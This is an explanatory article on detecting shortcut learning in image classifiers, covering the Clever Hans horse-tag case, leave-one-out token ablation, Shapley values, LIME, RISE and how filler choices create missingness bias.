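# Detecting shortcut learning in image classifiers by removing parts of the input

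## Shortcuts in image classifiers and the maps used to look for them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "horse" or "boat". Training fits its rules for choosing a label to thousands of labelled examples, so any pattern that goes with a label in those examples can become part of the rules. Shortcut learning happens when the classifier relies on a pattern that has no part in what the label means. Researchers mostly look for such patterns by making maps that mark which parts of an image led to the classifier's answer. They make these maps either by removing parts of the image and running the classifier again, or by using the classifier's internal computations.

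The best-known case is a comparison of two horse classifiers. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) tested a deep neural network and an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of photographs with twenty object classes. The Fisher vector classifier measures small local patterns all over the picture, pools them into a long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to the list. The two seemed equally good on horses when judged by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above those without. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45 per cent and the neural network 81.60. The paper then drew a heatmap for each using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a classifier's score among the pixels. The neural network's heatmap lay on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's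 lay almost entirely on the bottom-left corner, where closer inspection revealed a copyright tag.

Three years later, much the same group made the case famous with *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which reported that about one-fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. When they cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's decision stayed virtually unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". According to the paper's longer preprint, nobody had noticed the tags in almost a decade of work with the benchmark.

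In the standard definition, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of real use. In practice, people also use the word for the cue itself, which predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Many papers call such a cue a spurious feature. Machine-learning researchers use the name Clever Hans for models that reach the right answer through an unintended cue, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact watching its questioners' faces. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates this behavior with relying on a shortcut.

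The definition depends on separating what belongs to the label from what does not. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object without being part of it, such as fingers in pictures of the class "band aid". By extension, the core region of a picture is the part that shows what the label names, and the rest is the non-core region. In a show-jumping photograph labelled "horse", the horse is core, while the hurdle, the grass and the copyright tag are non-core, though only the tag depends on who took the picture.

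Non-core cues are common. Singla and Feizi took the five most important internal features for each of 232 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and asked crowd workers whether each feature showed the main object or something else. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes and reported 630 spurious features out of 5,000, with at least one in 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five were spurious. Because these counts depend on what one specially trained network learned and how crowd workers interpreted it, they indicate how much opportunity the data offer for shortcuts but are weak evidence of how heavily any other model relies on them.

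### Why a good test score does not rule out a shortcut

Developers usually test a classifier on pictures set aside at random from the same collection as the training pictures. If horse pictures carry a tag in the training set, they also carry it in the test set, so a rule based on the tag identifies horses correctly in both.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions. At least three rules fit the training images equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). These rules all give the same answers on similar images,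 so telling them apart requires images that break the link between position and shape. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia.

A model that relies on a shortcut can even score higher than one that doesn't when the test data resemble the training data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of their dog pictures and 20 per cent of their cat pictures and trained networks to tell the two animals apart. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random picture of one class above a random picture of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On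 test pictures watermarked in the same proportions, these networks scored 0.92, compared with 0.89 for networks trained with watermarks spread evenly across the two classes and 0.85 for networks trained without watermarks. When the researchers spread the watermarks evenly across the test pictures too, the networks trained on the uneven split dropped to 0.79, below both of the others. A developer who saw only the first results would have chosen the worst model for any setting in which the watermark carries no information.

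Collecting different test data helps reveal shortcuts, but it can miss some. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) showed that a model can rely on a shortcut that barely changes its accuracy. A cue that appears in few pictures can have little effect on average accuracy, even if it decides the model's answer every time it appears. This is the main practical reason for examining individual pictures region by region.

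### From pixels to a confidence

Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, and the two designs relevant here are the convolutional network and the vision transformer. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge, and stacks layers of them so that later layers respond to larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, directly to sequences of these patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches has 14 patches along each side, or 196 in all. The model turns each patch into a vector, called a token. In every layer, each token takes in a mixture of information from the others, weighted by what are called attention weights.

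Either kind of network ends with one raw number per class, the logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into confidences that add up to one. If $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, the confidence is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a model has only three classes and gives "horse" a logit of 4, "car" 2 and "boat" 1. The confidence for "horse" is then about 0.84. If some change to the picture raises the "car" logit to 4 and leaves the other two alone, the confidence for "horse" drops to about 0.49, although the evidence for a horse has not changed at all. Anyone who reads a fall in confidence as lost evidence for the class has to keep this in mind. (The Fisher vector classifier had a separate detector for each of its twenty classes, so the complication does not arise in the horse case.)

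### Three kinds of map

Input ablation removes part of the image, runs the model again and records how far its confidence in the class falls. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) do this in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* by deleting each of the 196 tokens in turn. The resulting map shows how the output changes when each part is removed.

A saliency map is made by working backwards through the model from the score to the pixels, without changing the image. This can be done using gradients (how fast the score changes as a pixel changes), the activity of internal units, or shares of relevance, as in the horse study. Broadly, the map shows what the output is sensitive to, although relevance methods have the slightly different aim of measuring how much each pixel contributed to the score.

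An attention map shows how much weight a transformer gives each token when it updates the others. These weights show where the model routes information, but that information can have little effect on the model's final score.

So the three maps can differ for the same picture without any of them being wrong. All three can also miss a shortcut, because a map can only mark a cue that has a specific location. A copyright tag has one, but the properties of a particular scanner, which the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists among the shortcuts in medical imaging, may be spread over the whole image. Singla and Feizi similarly warn that their own heatmaps might not reveal signals such as gender or race. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that most work with saliency maps still involves looking at pictures one by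 one for cues that a person can see.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Another weakness of looking at pictures one by one is that people prefer maps that make sense to them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities that earlier papers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reaches its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. For the Fisher vector classifier, a heatmap over the horse's head would have been more plausible but less faithful than the one over the corner.

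Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language models, but their argument also applies to images. They hold that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They add that showing an explanation is useful does not show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, trust the right answers more often and do better at their task, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works.

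The same objection applies to scoring a map by how well it matches human annotations. This would be self-defeating in a search for shortcuts, because a score that favours maps highlighting the labelled object would have penalised the one map that led to the copyright tag. A better approach is to check the map against the model's behaviour, for example by erasing the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. Such checks also make assumptions, including that the parts of the input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any method would prove faithful for every model and input, and called for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which conclusions vary with the task and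 the model.

### Dependence, location and failure

A report of a shortcut usually combines three claims: the model's output depends on a certain region, that region lies outside the object, and the cue in it is a shortcut that will fail on new data. The watermark case supports each claim with different evidence.

The heatmap over the corner raised the suspicion that the Fisher vector classifier depended on the tag, but could not settle it, especially as Clark and colleagues later found that saliency maps mark watermarks even for models that never saw one in training. The edits are much stronger evidence. With the tag cut out, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The neural network still did, so the editing had not simply ruined the photograph. Pasting the tag onto the sports car showed that the tag could produce the answer "horse" without a horse in the picture.

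None of this shows where the object is, so someone has to mark it, usually with a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge in their 2016 paper that boxes are crude, since a box around a slim, tilted aeroplane at lift-off also includes a good deal of sky. A tag in the corner of a picture is an easy case because it falls outside the box, but a tag printed across the horse's flank would fall inside and be no less of a shortcut. In a subtler case, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool in pictures of sheep and ignored the animal's shape. The wool is inside the box, but one can still doubt that a classifier that detects wool has learned to recognise sheep.

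Whether a cue will fail depends on the world as much as on the model, so the evidence has to come from data. The evidence that the tag would fail is good. Tags appeared distinctively on horse pictures in this collection, nothing about horses makes them carry copyright notices, and the sports car shows on a small scale what happens when the tag appears without a horse. It is less clear how much accuracy the classifier would lose. Four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so a classifier with an average precision of 80 per cent must have had other cues. The preprint reports that many of the untagged pictures came from show-jumping events and that the classifier used the hurdles as one cue.

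It is harder to decide whether water counts as a shortcut. The same Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Most photographed boats are afloat, so the cue would still work on ordinary holiday pictures, but it would not work for a harbour authority counting boats in dry dock. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and whether a cue like water is a shortcut depends on where someone plans to use the classifier.

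Depending on a non-core cue can also help a model. Clark and colleagues point out that when a watermark is equally common in every class and overlaps the object, the best possible model may have to detect the mark to discount it. Removing the mark could then change the output of a model that has learned no shortcut.

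## Scoring image regions by removing them

Cutting the copyright tag out of a horse picture and rerunning the classifier tests one region. Input ablation repeats this test for every region and maps the results. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 published explanation methods follow this pattern and differ only in how they remove part of the input, which model output they measure, and how they summarize the results, either as a score for each part or as a short list of important parts. Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

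The simplest version is leave-one-out, which removes one region at a time from the otherwise complete image. Kang and colleagues apply it to ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 196 tokens per image. They first run the model on the complete image and record its confidence $\hat{y}$ in a chosen class. Then they delete token $k$ from the input sequence, run the model on the other 195 tokens and record the new confidence, $\hat{y}_{-k}$. The influence score of the token is the fall in confidence:

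$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}.$$

They put the token back, delete the next one and continue until all 196 tokens have a score. They then arrange the scores on the 14 by 14 grid of patches to form a map of the picture.

Each image takes 197 runs of the model (forward passes), one for the complete image and one for each token. Kang and colleagues scored 38,775 ImageNet images with three models, or about 23 million runs in total. The runs are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at a time, but they acknowledge that the method can require too much computation where computing power is scarce.

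Most scores are small. On pictures that all three models classified correctly, the model trained on labels from the start lost an average of 0.06 in confidence when the highest-scoring token was masked, and 0.20 when the top 20 tokens, about a tenth of the picture, were masked. A model first trained to reconstruct missing patches lost only 0.03 and 0.08. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) likewise found that a smaller vision transformer's prediction usually stayed the same even when they removed large parts of the image. A map full of small scores is therefore normal and is poor evidence that a model has no shortcut.

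A negative score means that confidence rose when the token was removed. Often the token shows something that supports another class, such as a cat beside the labelled dog. But the labelled object itself can also have negative scores. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues give two reasons in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. The labelled class may share a feature with another class, and that feature may be stronger evidence for the other class. Or a region may raise the logit of the labelled class but raise the logits of competing classes more.

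Suppose a model that classifies images as either "horse" or "donkey" gives "horse" a logit of 3 and "donkey" a logit of 2, so its confidence in "horse" is 0.73. Removing the muzzle lowers the "horse" logit by 0.5 and the "donkey" logit by 1.5. The muzzle was evidence for a horse, but confidence in "horse" rises to 0.88 without it, so the muzzle gets a score of −0.15.

### Which class, which number and how large a region

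When a model misclassifies an image, the maps for the true class and the predicted class differ. Suppose a softmax classifier labels a sports car "horse" because the copyright tag was pasted onto the picture. If we score the class "horse", the tag gets a large positive score, since the wrong answer depends on it. If we score "sports car", the tag gets a negative score, because removing it raises the model's confidence in the right answer. Someone who looked only for high positive scores on the true class would miss the cause of the error.

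Kang and colleagues define their score for the true class, and they separately analyse pictures that at least one model got wrong. For a misclassified picture, their map shows the little evidence there is for the right answer. The cue behind the mistake is easier to find by scoring the predicted class instead. In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for the class "cow" picked out the one black sheep.

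It also helps to record which class's score rises when the chosen class's score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and noted the most probable label at each position. The label was "Pomeranian" for most positions but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. Saving all the logits from each run requires no extra runs and lets the analyst choose a different class to examine later.

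The next choice is which number to subtract. Confidence is easy to read but depends on every class at once, as the donkey example shows. The logit of the chosen class avoids this, but it has the opposite fault. If removing a region lowers every logit by 2, the confidences stay exactly the same, yet the logit score suggests an important region. The margin, meaning the chosen class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, measures the lead over the strongest competitor. A close relative is the log-odds,

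$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log\sum_{j\neq c} e^{z_j},$$

which compares the chosen class with all the others together. With two classes, the margin and the log-odds are the same number. In the donkey example, the muzzle scores +0.5 by logit and −1 by margin. Both are correct, but they measure different things: support for "horse" by itself, and support for "horse" over "donkey".

Some methods track the model's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is given the true label. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the true class, so tracking it cannot explain why the model chose a particular wrong class.

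The size of the region also matters. A single token covers about half a per cent of the image, so a copyright tag may span several, and the model may still recognise the text after one is removed. A block of two by two or four by four tokens is more likely to cover the whole tag but locates it less precisely. Segments, or superpixels, are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture. They can follow the outline of a horse or a stretch of grass, but Petsiuk and colleagues warn that they may not match the regions the model uses. For example, a translucent watermark across both sky and grass would probably be split between several segments.

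### Saturation

Confidence cannot go above one, so a model that is already very sure has evidence to spare. The effect is easiest to see with two classes, where confidence depends only on the margin $m$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

If the margin is 4, confidence is 0.982. Removing a region worth 1 unit of margin lowers confidence to 0.953, so the region scores 0.029. If the margin is 1, confidence is 0.731, and removing a region worth the same 1 unit lowers it to 0.500. That region scores 0.231, almost eight times as much for the same loss of evidence.

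This makes raw confidence scores hard to compare between pictures. An average over a dataset gives most weight to pictures where the model had low confidence, so a shortcut that appears mostly in easy pictures can look harmless.

Within one picture, switching from confidence to log-odds keeps the regions in the same order, because one always rises with the other, but it changes the ratios between their scores. At a margin of 4, a region whose removal lowers the log-odds by 4 has a confidence score of 0.482, and a region whose removal lowers them by 1 has a score of 0.029, so a fourfold difference in evidence becomes a sixteenfold difference in score. Any measure that divides one influence score by another, as the Token Spuriosity Index does, is distorted in the same way.

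Saturation can also look like overlap between regions. If four regions each contribute 1 unit to a margin of 4, with no overlap, their separate confidence losses add up to about 0.12, while removing all four together lowers confidence by 0.48. This gap comes entirely from the shape of the confidence curve. In units of margin, the sum of the separate losses and the joint loss are both 4. Comparisons between single regions and groups should therefore use the margin or the log-odds.

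### When two regions carry the same cue

Image regions are sometimes redundant, and leave-one-out can then fail completely. Suppose a watermark covers two tokens, A and B, and the model's confidence is 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.3 if both are missing. Removing either token alone leaves confidence at 0.9, so both score zero. A map of single-token scores therefore misses the watermark, even though removing both tokens lowers confidence by 0.6.

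Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to correlated features that matter a great deal together. Kang and colleagues correctly state that their method assigns zero influence to a token whose removal changes nothing, but a token with zero influence may still matter to the model.

The standard remedy is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the tokens and the winnings are the confidence. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ tokens and $u(S)$ the confidence when only the tokens in the set $S$ remain. The Shapley value of token $i$ is

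$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in confidence from adding token $i$ to a particular set of other tokens, and the formula takes a weighted average over all such sets. Adding the tokens to an empty image one at a time, recording the change in confidence when token $i$ is added, and averaging that change over every possible order gives the same result.

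One term in the sum is the leave-one-out score. When $S$ contains every token except $i$, the bracket equals $\Delta_i$ and the binomial coefficient equals 1, so this term enters with weight $1/n$:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\Delta_i + \text{terms from smaller sets}.$$

Kang and colleagues give the same relation with $n = 196$. This relation does not make the influence score an approximation to the Shapley value, because smaller sets account for the other 195/196 of the weight in the Shapley value. The two scores agree when a token adds the same amount to every set, but can differ greatly when the amount varies.

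For the watermark, token A adds 0.6 to any set that lacks B and nothing to any set that contains it. There are $\binom{n-2}{s}$ sets of size $s$ without A or B, so

$$\phi_A = \frac{0.6}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}\frac{\binom{n-2}{s}}{\binom{n-1}{s}} = \frac{0.6}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}\frac{n-1-s}{n-1} = \frac{0.6}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{2} = 0.3.$$

The random orders give the same answer more quickly. A comes before B in half of them and adds 0.6 only in those, so its value is 0.3. B's value is also 0.3, so the two values add up to the full drop.

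The Shapley value does not show how the tokens work together, though. In the table, removing the whole watermark always lowers the classifier's output by 0.6, but the two tokens combine in different ways.

| How the two tokens work | Leave-one-out score of each | Fall when both are gone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Each adds half | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
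| The model needs both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row, but removing each region alone and then removing them together distinguishes the three cases. In the last row, leave-one-out counts the same 0.6 twice.

When many regions carry the same cue, even their Shapley values can also look negligible. If any one of 20 patches of grass is enough for the answer "cow" and the grass is worth 0.6 in total, each patch gets 0.03. To see how much the grass matters, one has to add up the patches' values or remove all the grass together.

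A shortcut can be redundant with the object. If a model outputs "horse" whenever an image contains either a horse or a tag, removing the tag from an ordinary horse picture does not change the output. The shortcut can be detected only when the horse is gone and the model still outputs "horse". Pasting the tag onto a sports car tests for this, and so does measuring the confidence that remains after the whole object is removed.

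### Removing many regions at once

The simplest way to remove several tokens together is to use a larger patch. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to know whether a network was finding the object or just using its surroundings, which is the central question about many shortcuts. In three example pictures, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the object, and they concluded that the model was locating it. The drop shows that the object mattered, but a model that also relied on the surroundings could produce the same result.

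One of their examples, a photograph of a car, shows why it is worth measuring the classifier's output instead of the network's internal activity. The strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to removing the wheel. Someone who looked only at the internal feature might have reported the text as a shortcut.

A sliding square needs one run per position. A four-by-four block of tokens, moved one token at a time, has 121 positions in a 14 by 14 grid, so it takes fewer runs than the 196 needed to score every token separately. It finds a redundant cue if the copies are close enough together for the square to cover them all, but if the same logo appears in two opposite corners, the square always leaves one visible.

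LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, can deal with separated copies. It switches random combinations of regions off, records the model's output for each altered image, and fits a simple additive model in which every region that remains contributes a fixed amount. The fitted amounts $b_i$ are the scores. When only the regions in $S$ remain, the additive model predicts a confidence $g(S)$, which is a baseline plus the amounts for those regions. LIME chooses the baseline and the amounts that minimise

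$$\sum_{S} w_S\,\big[u(S)-g(S)\big]^2 + P,$$

where $w_S$ sets how much each altered image counts and $P$ is a penalty that usually pushes small scores to zero.

LIME's scores depend heavily on how it weights the combinations of regions. Covert and colleagues proved that, without the penalty, LIME gives the leave-one-out scores if it counts only the complete image and the images with one region missing. If all combinations count equally, it gives the Banzhaf value, the plain average of what a region adds to each possible set of other regions. Another set of weights, which favours nearly complete and nearly empty images, gives the Shapley value. For the two-token watermark, these three versions give each token a score of 0, 0.3 and 0.3, respectively. A report that used LIME therefore needs to state the weights. It also needs to state the penalty, which can erase a cue spread over many weak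 regions.

Fitting 196 separate scores takes at least 197 altered images, and usually many more for a stable result. Using fewer, larger segments reduces the number of images needed. Petsiuk and colleagues accept that LIME's approximation is fairly good close to one image, but object that a linear model may not faithfully represent a sufficiently complex network. For example, if A or B alone has the same effect as both together, no fixed scores for A and B can reproduce that effect.

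RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, avoids fitting a model. It covers the image with many random masks, records the confidence for each masked image, and scores each pixel by the average confidence over the masks that leave it visible. With $N$ masks $M_1,\dots,M_N$, the score of pixel $\lambda$ in image $I$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda),$$

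where $f$ is the model's confidence, $\odot$ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility of a pixel.

To make each mask, RISE draws a small grid of randomly visible and hidden cells, enlarges it with soft edges and shifts it by a random number of pixels. Masking individual pixels at random would produce far too many possible masks, and slight pixel changes can distort a network's confidence. RISE needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works for any type of classifier.

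The scores need careful reading because even an irrelevant region gets a positive one. Suppose each token in the watermark picture is visible half the time, independently of the others. Confidence is always 0.9 when A is visible. It averages 0.75 when a patch of empty sky is visible, because at least one watermark token is visible in three-quarters of the masks. The difference of 0.15 is the evidence for the watermark. With ten interchangeable copies, it would shrink to 0.0006, because random masks would hardly ever hide all ten. RISE's coarse cells help when the copies are neighbours, but not when they are scattered.

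Random masks also add sampling noise. If confidence varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.3, estimating one region's average with a standard error of 0.01 requires 900 masks that leave that region visible. If each mask shows half of the image, this takes about 1,800 runs, compared with 197 for leave-one-out, which has no sampling noise.

Computing exact Shapley values for 196 tokens would take about $10^{59}$ runs, one for each of the $2^{196}$ combinations, so researchers estimate them from samples. One method adds the tokens in random orders. A hundred orders take about 19,500 runs and would give token A a score of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.03. Another method, KernelSHAP, samples combinations and fits LIME's additive model with the Shapley weights. Some methods train a second network to predict the scores in a single run, but any errors in its predictions carry over to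 the map.

Covert and colleagues argue that Shapley values give the most complete account, because they include interactions between regions and add up to the difference between the full and the empty image. The case for using them to find shortcuts is weaker. Half of the Shapley weight falls on images with more than half of their tokens missing, and how a model handles such fragments may have little bearing on how it classifies whole photographs. Although a leave-one-out score misses redundant cues, it measures the effect of one specific edit that anyone can repeat.

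A way to uncover redundancy that takes less computation is to keep deleting regions that do not matter until only those that do remain. Covert and colleagues describe an existing method, minimal image representation, that repeatedly removes groups of features that do not reduce confidence. In the watermark picture, it would delete one of the two tokens without reducing confidence, and the other would then become essential. Covert and colleagues consider it a weakness that such methods tend to keep only one of several related features. This matters less when looking for a shortcut, because one remaining piece of the watermark is enough to show where to look.

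### Single tokens first, then groups

These strengths and weaknesses suggest starting with the cheap, exact scores and then using groups to look for what they miss.

1. Run the model on the complete picture and save all its logits. Score the predicted class and, if the prediction is wrong, the true class as well.

2. Remove each token in turn and save the logits again. Calculate both the confidence score and the log-odds score, and look at strongly negative tokens as well as strongly positive ones.

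3. Remove blocks across the whole picture, including areas where every token scored near zero. Building groups only from high-scoring tokens would miss the redundant watermark. The 49 separate two-by-two blocks and the 121 positions of a four-by-four block bring the total to 367 runs per picture.

4. For each block, compare the fall in log-odds with the sum of its tokens' separate falls. A much larger joint fall points to redundancy, and a much smaller one to tokens that work only together. Remove equally large groups from other places for comparison, since the choice of filler matters more as the removed area grows.

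5. Remove matching regions together even if they are far apart, such as all visible text, all four corners or all the grass. If it is unclear which combinations matter, divide the picture into about ten meaningful groups. Exact Shapley values for ten groups take only 1,024 runs.

6. Remove the whole object. If the model still gives the same answer with high confidence, score the remaining tokens one by one in the reduced picture, where the object can no longer hide a shortcut that leads to the same answer.

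## Choosing what stands in for a removed region

For most networks, removing a region means replacing it. A convolutional network's filters take a number at every position, so no part of the image can be left empty. Skipping a pixel in a filter's weighted sum has the same effect as setting it to zero, which still represents a colour. Zero is black in raw pixels, but mid-grey in the many programs that subtract the training set's average colour before the first layer.

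The filler also creates an outline. Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of its right-hand neighbour. On an even patch of grass with brightness 0.6, it gives 0. Painting the right half of the patch black makes it give −0.6 along the border, as a real edge in the scene could. Later layers combine such responses to detect shapes.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore separate three changes that happen together when someone masks a region: the old content disappears, a new colour appears, and the mask adds a shape of its own. An influence score should measure only the first. Missingness bias is the change in prediction that comes from the other two. If $\hat{y}_{\text{fill}}$ is the confidence with the filler in place and $\hat{y}_{\text{absent}}$ the confidence if the region were truly absent,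 then

$$\hat{y}-\hat{y}_{\text{fill}} = (\hat{y}-\hat{y}_{\text{absent}}) + (\hat{y}_{\text{absent}}-\hat{y}_{\text{fill}}).$$

The first bracket is the influence and the second is the bias. Nobody can measure them separately in a standard convolutional network, because it has no defined output for an incomplete image. Researchers have to detect the bias indirectly, for example by changing the filler or checking whether predictions shift towards classes unrelated to the picture.

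### What each filler leaves behind

Black is the most common filler, and it can be evidence for another class. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out the bird in pictures of prairie grouse, the network often answered "black grouse". It also mistook blacked-out bee-eaters for kites or vultures. Someone who blacks out the bird to measure how much the background supports the right answer would underestimate that support, because the black shape shifts the prediction toward another class.

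The mean colour of the dataset, usually a grey, is less extreme, but it can cause the opposite error. Obelisks are mostly grey, so a grey mask cut along an obelisk's outline still looks much like an obelisk. Similarly, a black mask in the shape of sunglasses looks much like sunglasses. If the network still predicts "sunglasses", an analyst may conclude that it relies on the face or the beach, when it has recognised the silhouette.

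To measure how much a mask's shape reveals about the object it covers, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked the labelled object along its outline and recorded the accuracy. They then cut the mask into quarters, moved each to the opposite corner and measured accuracy again. This scrambled mask has the same area and colour but no longer has the object's shape. For sunglasses and obelisks, the gap in accuracy between the outline mask and the scrambled mask was much smaller with black or grey than with a method that hides the mask from the network. For T-shirts, accuracy was even higher with the outline mask than with the scrambled one.

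Jain and colleagues filled removed regions with the mean colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for every pixel (noise), and found much the same bias as with black.

Blurring a region avoids a hard edge but leaves some of the content. When Jain and colleagues blurred whole images, they could still roughly make out what many of them showed. Their convolutional network was less biased with blur than with flat colours, but this is hard to count as an improvement when some of the content remains. A blurred copyright tag becomes an illegible pale smear in the corner, which may still be enough for a classifier that depends on the tag.

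Inpainting uses a second network, a generative model, to fill the gap with plausible content. The result looks natural, but Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a model filling in a dog's missing snout may simply paint another snout. This is a particular danger when looking for shortcuts, because an inpainting model that has seen many show-jumping photographs might put the hurdle back. The hurdle would then get a score near zero even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

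### How far the filler can distort predictions

Jain and colleagues coined the term "missingness bias" and measured the bias on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They removed increasing numbers of 16-by-16-pixel patches from each picture, either in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, but for ViT-S they deleted the corresponding tokens (token dropping) so that no filler entered the model.

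With half of the patches removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of scattered black squares resembles. ViT-S still spread its predictions fairly evenly over the classes. For a picture of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing, while ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". Once a quarter of the picture was removed, ResNet-50's changed predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to its original ones.

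The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight filler colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured how much the two lists of top-scoring regions overlapped. ResNet-50's lists overlapped barely more than random lists would, so an analyst who used red and one who used blue would have reported different causes for the same prediction.

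They then removed the top-scoring regions and counted how many predictions stayed the same. For each network they compared four sets of LIME scores: its own, those of an identical design trained from a different random start, those of the other design, and random ones. On ViT-S, removing regions by its own scores changed predictions fastest. On ResNet-50, all four sets did about equally well, so the network's own scores were no better than random. ResNet-50's scores may still have contained information, because the result also depends on the filler. If black squares change the prediction wherever they fall, even perfect scores cannot beat random ones.

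The main comparison also changes both the network and the way patches are removed. Jain and colleagues separated the two effects by testing ViT-S with blacked-out pixels as well. It was already much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens instead reduced the bias further. So part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself and would remain with a crude filler such as black pixels.

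Black patches can still badly distort a transformer's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on brain scans and masked parts of the scans in black. Predictions drifted towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. This also happened when the researchers avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

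Most of this evidence comes from pictures with a large part missing, and Sridhar and colleagues report that the bias depends strongly on how much is missing. LIME, RISE and Shapley values often hide half of the picture, so they are the most vulnerable to this bias. Leave-one-out hides a single patch and should be much less biased, but its scores are so small that even a slight bias could reorder them.

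### Masking inside a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking brings convolutional networks closer to ignoring a removed region. The method carries a mask through the network alongside the image. Before each convolution, it fills a narrow band inside the masked area with averages of the neighbouring visible values to avoid a sudden edge. After the convolution, it passes on only the outputs that depended on at least one visible input. Near the end of the network, it restricts the usual average over all positions to the visible ones. The hidden pixels therefore cannot affect the answer, and the network needs no retraining.

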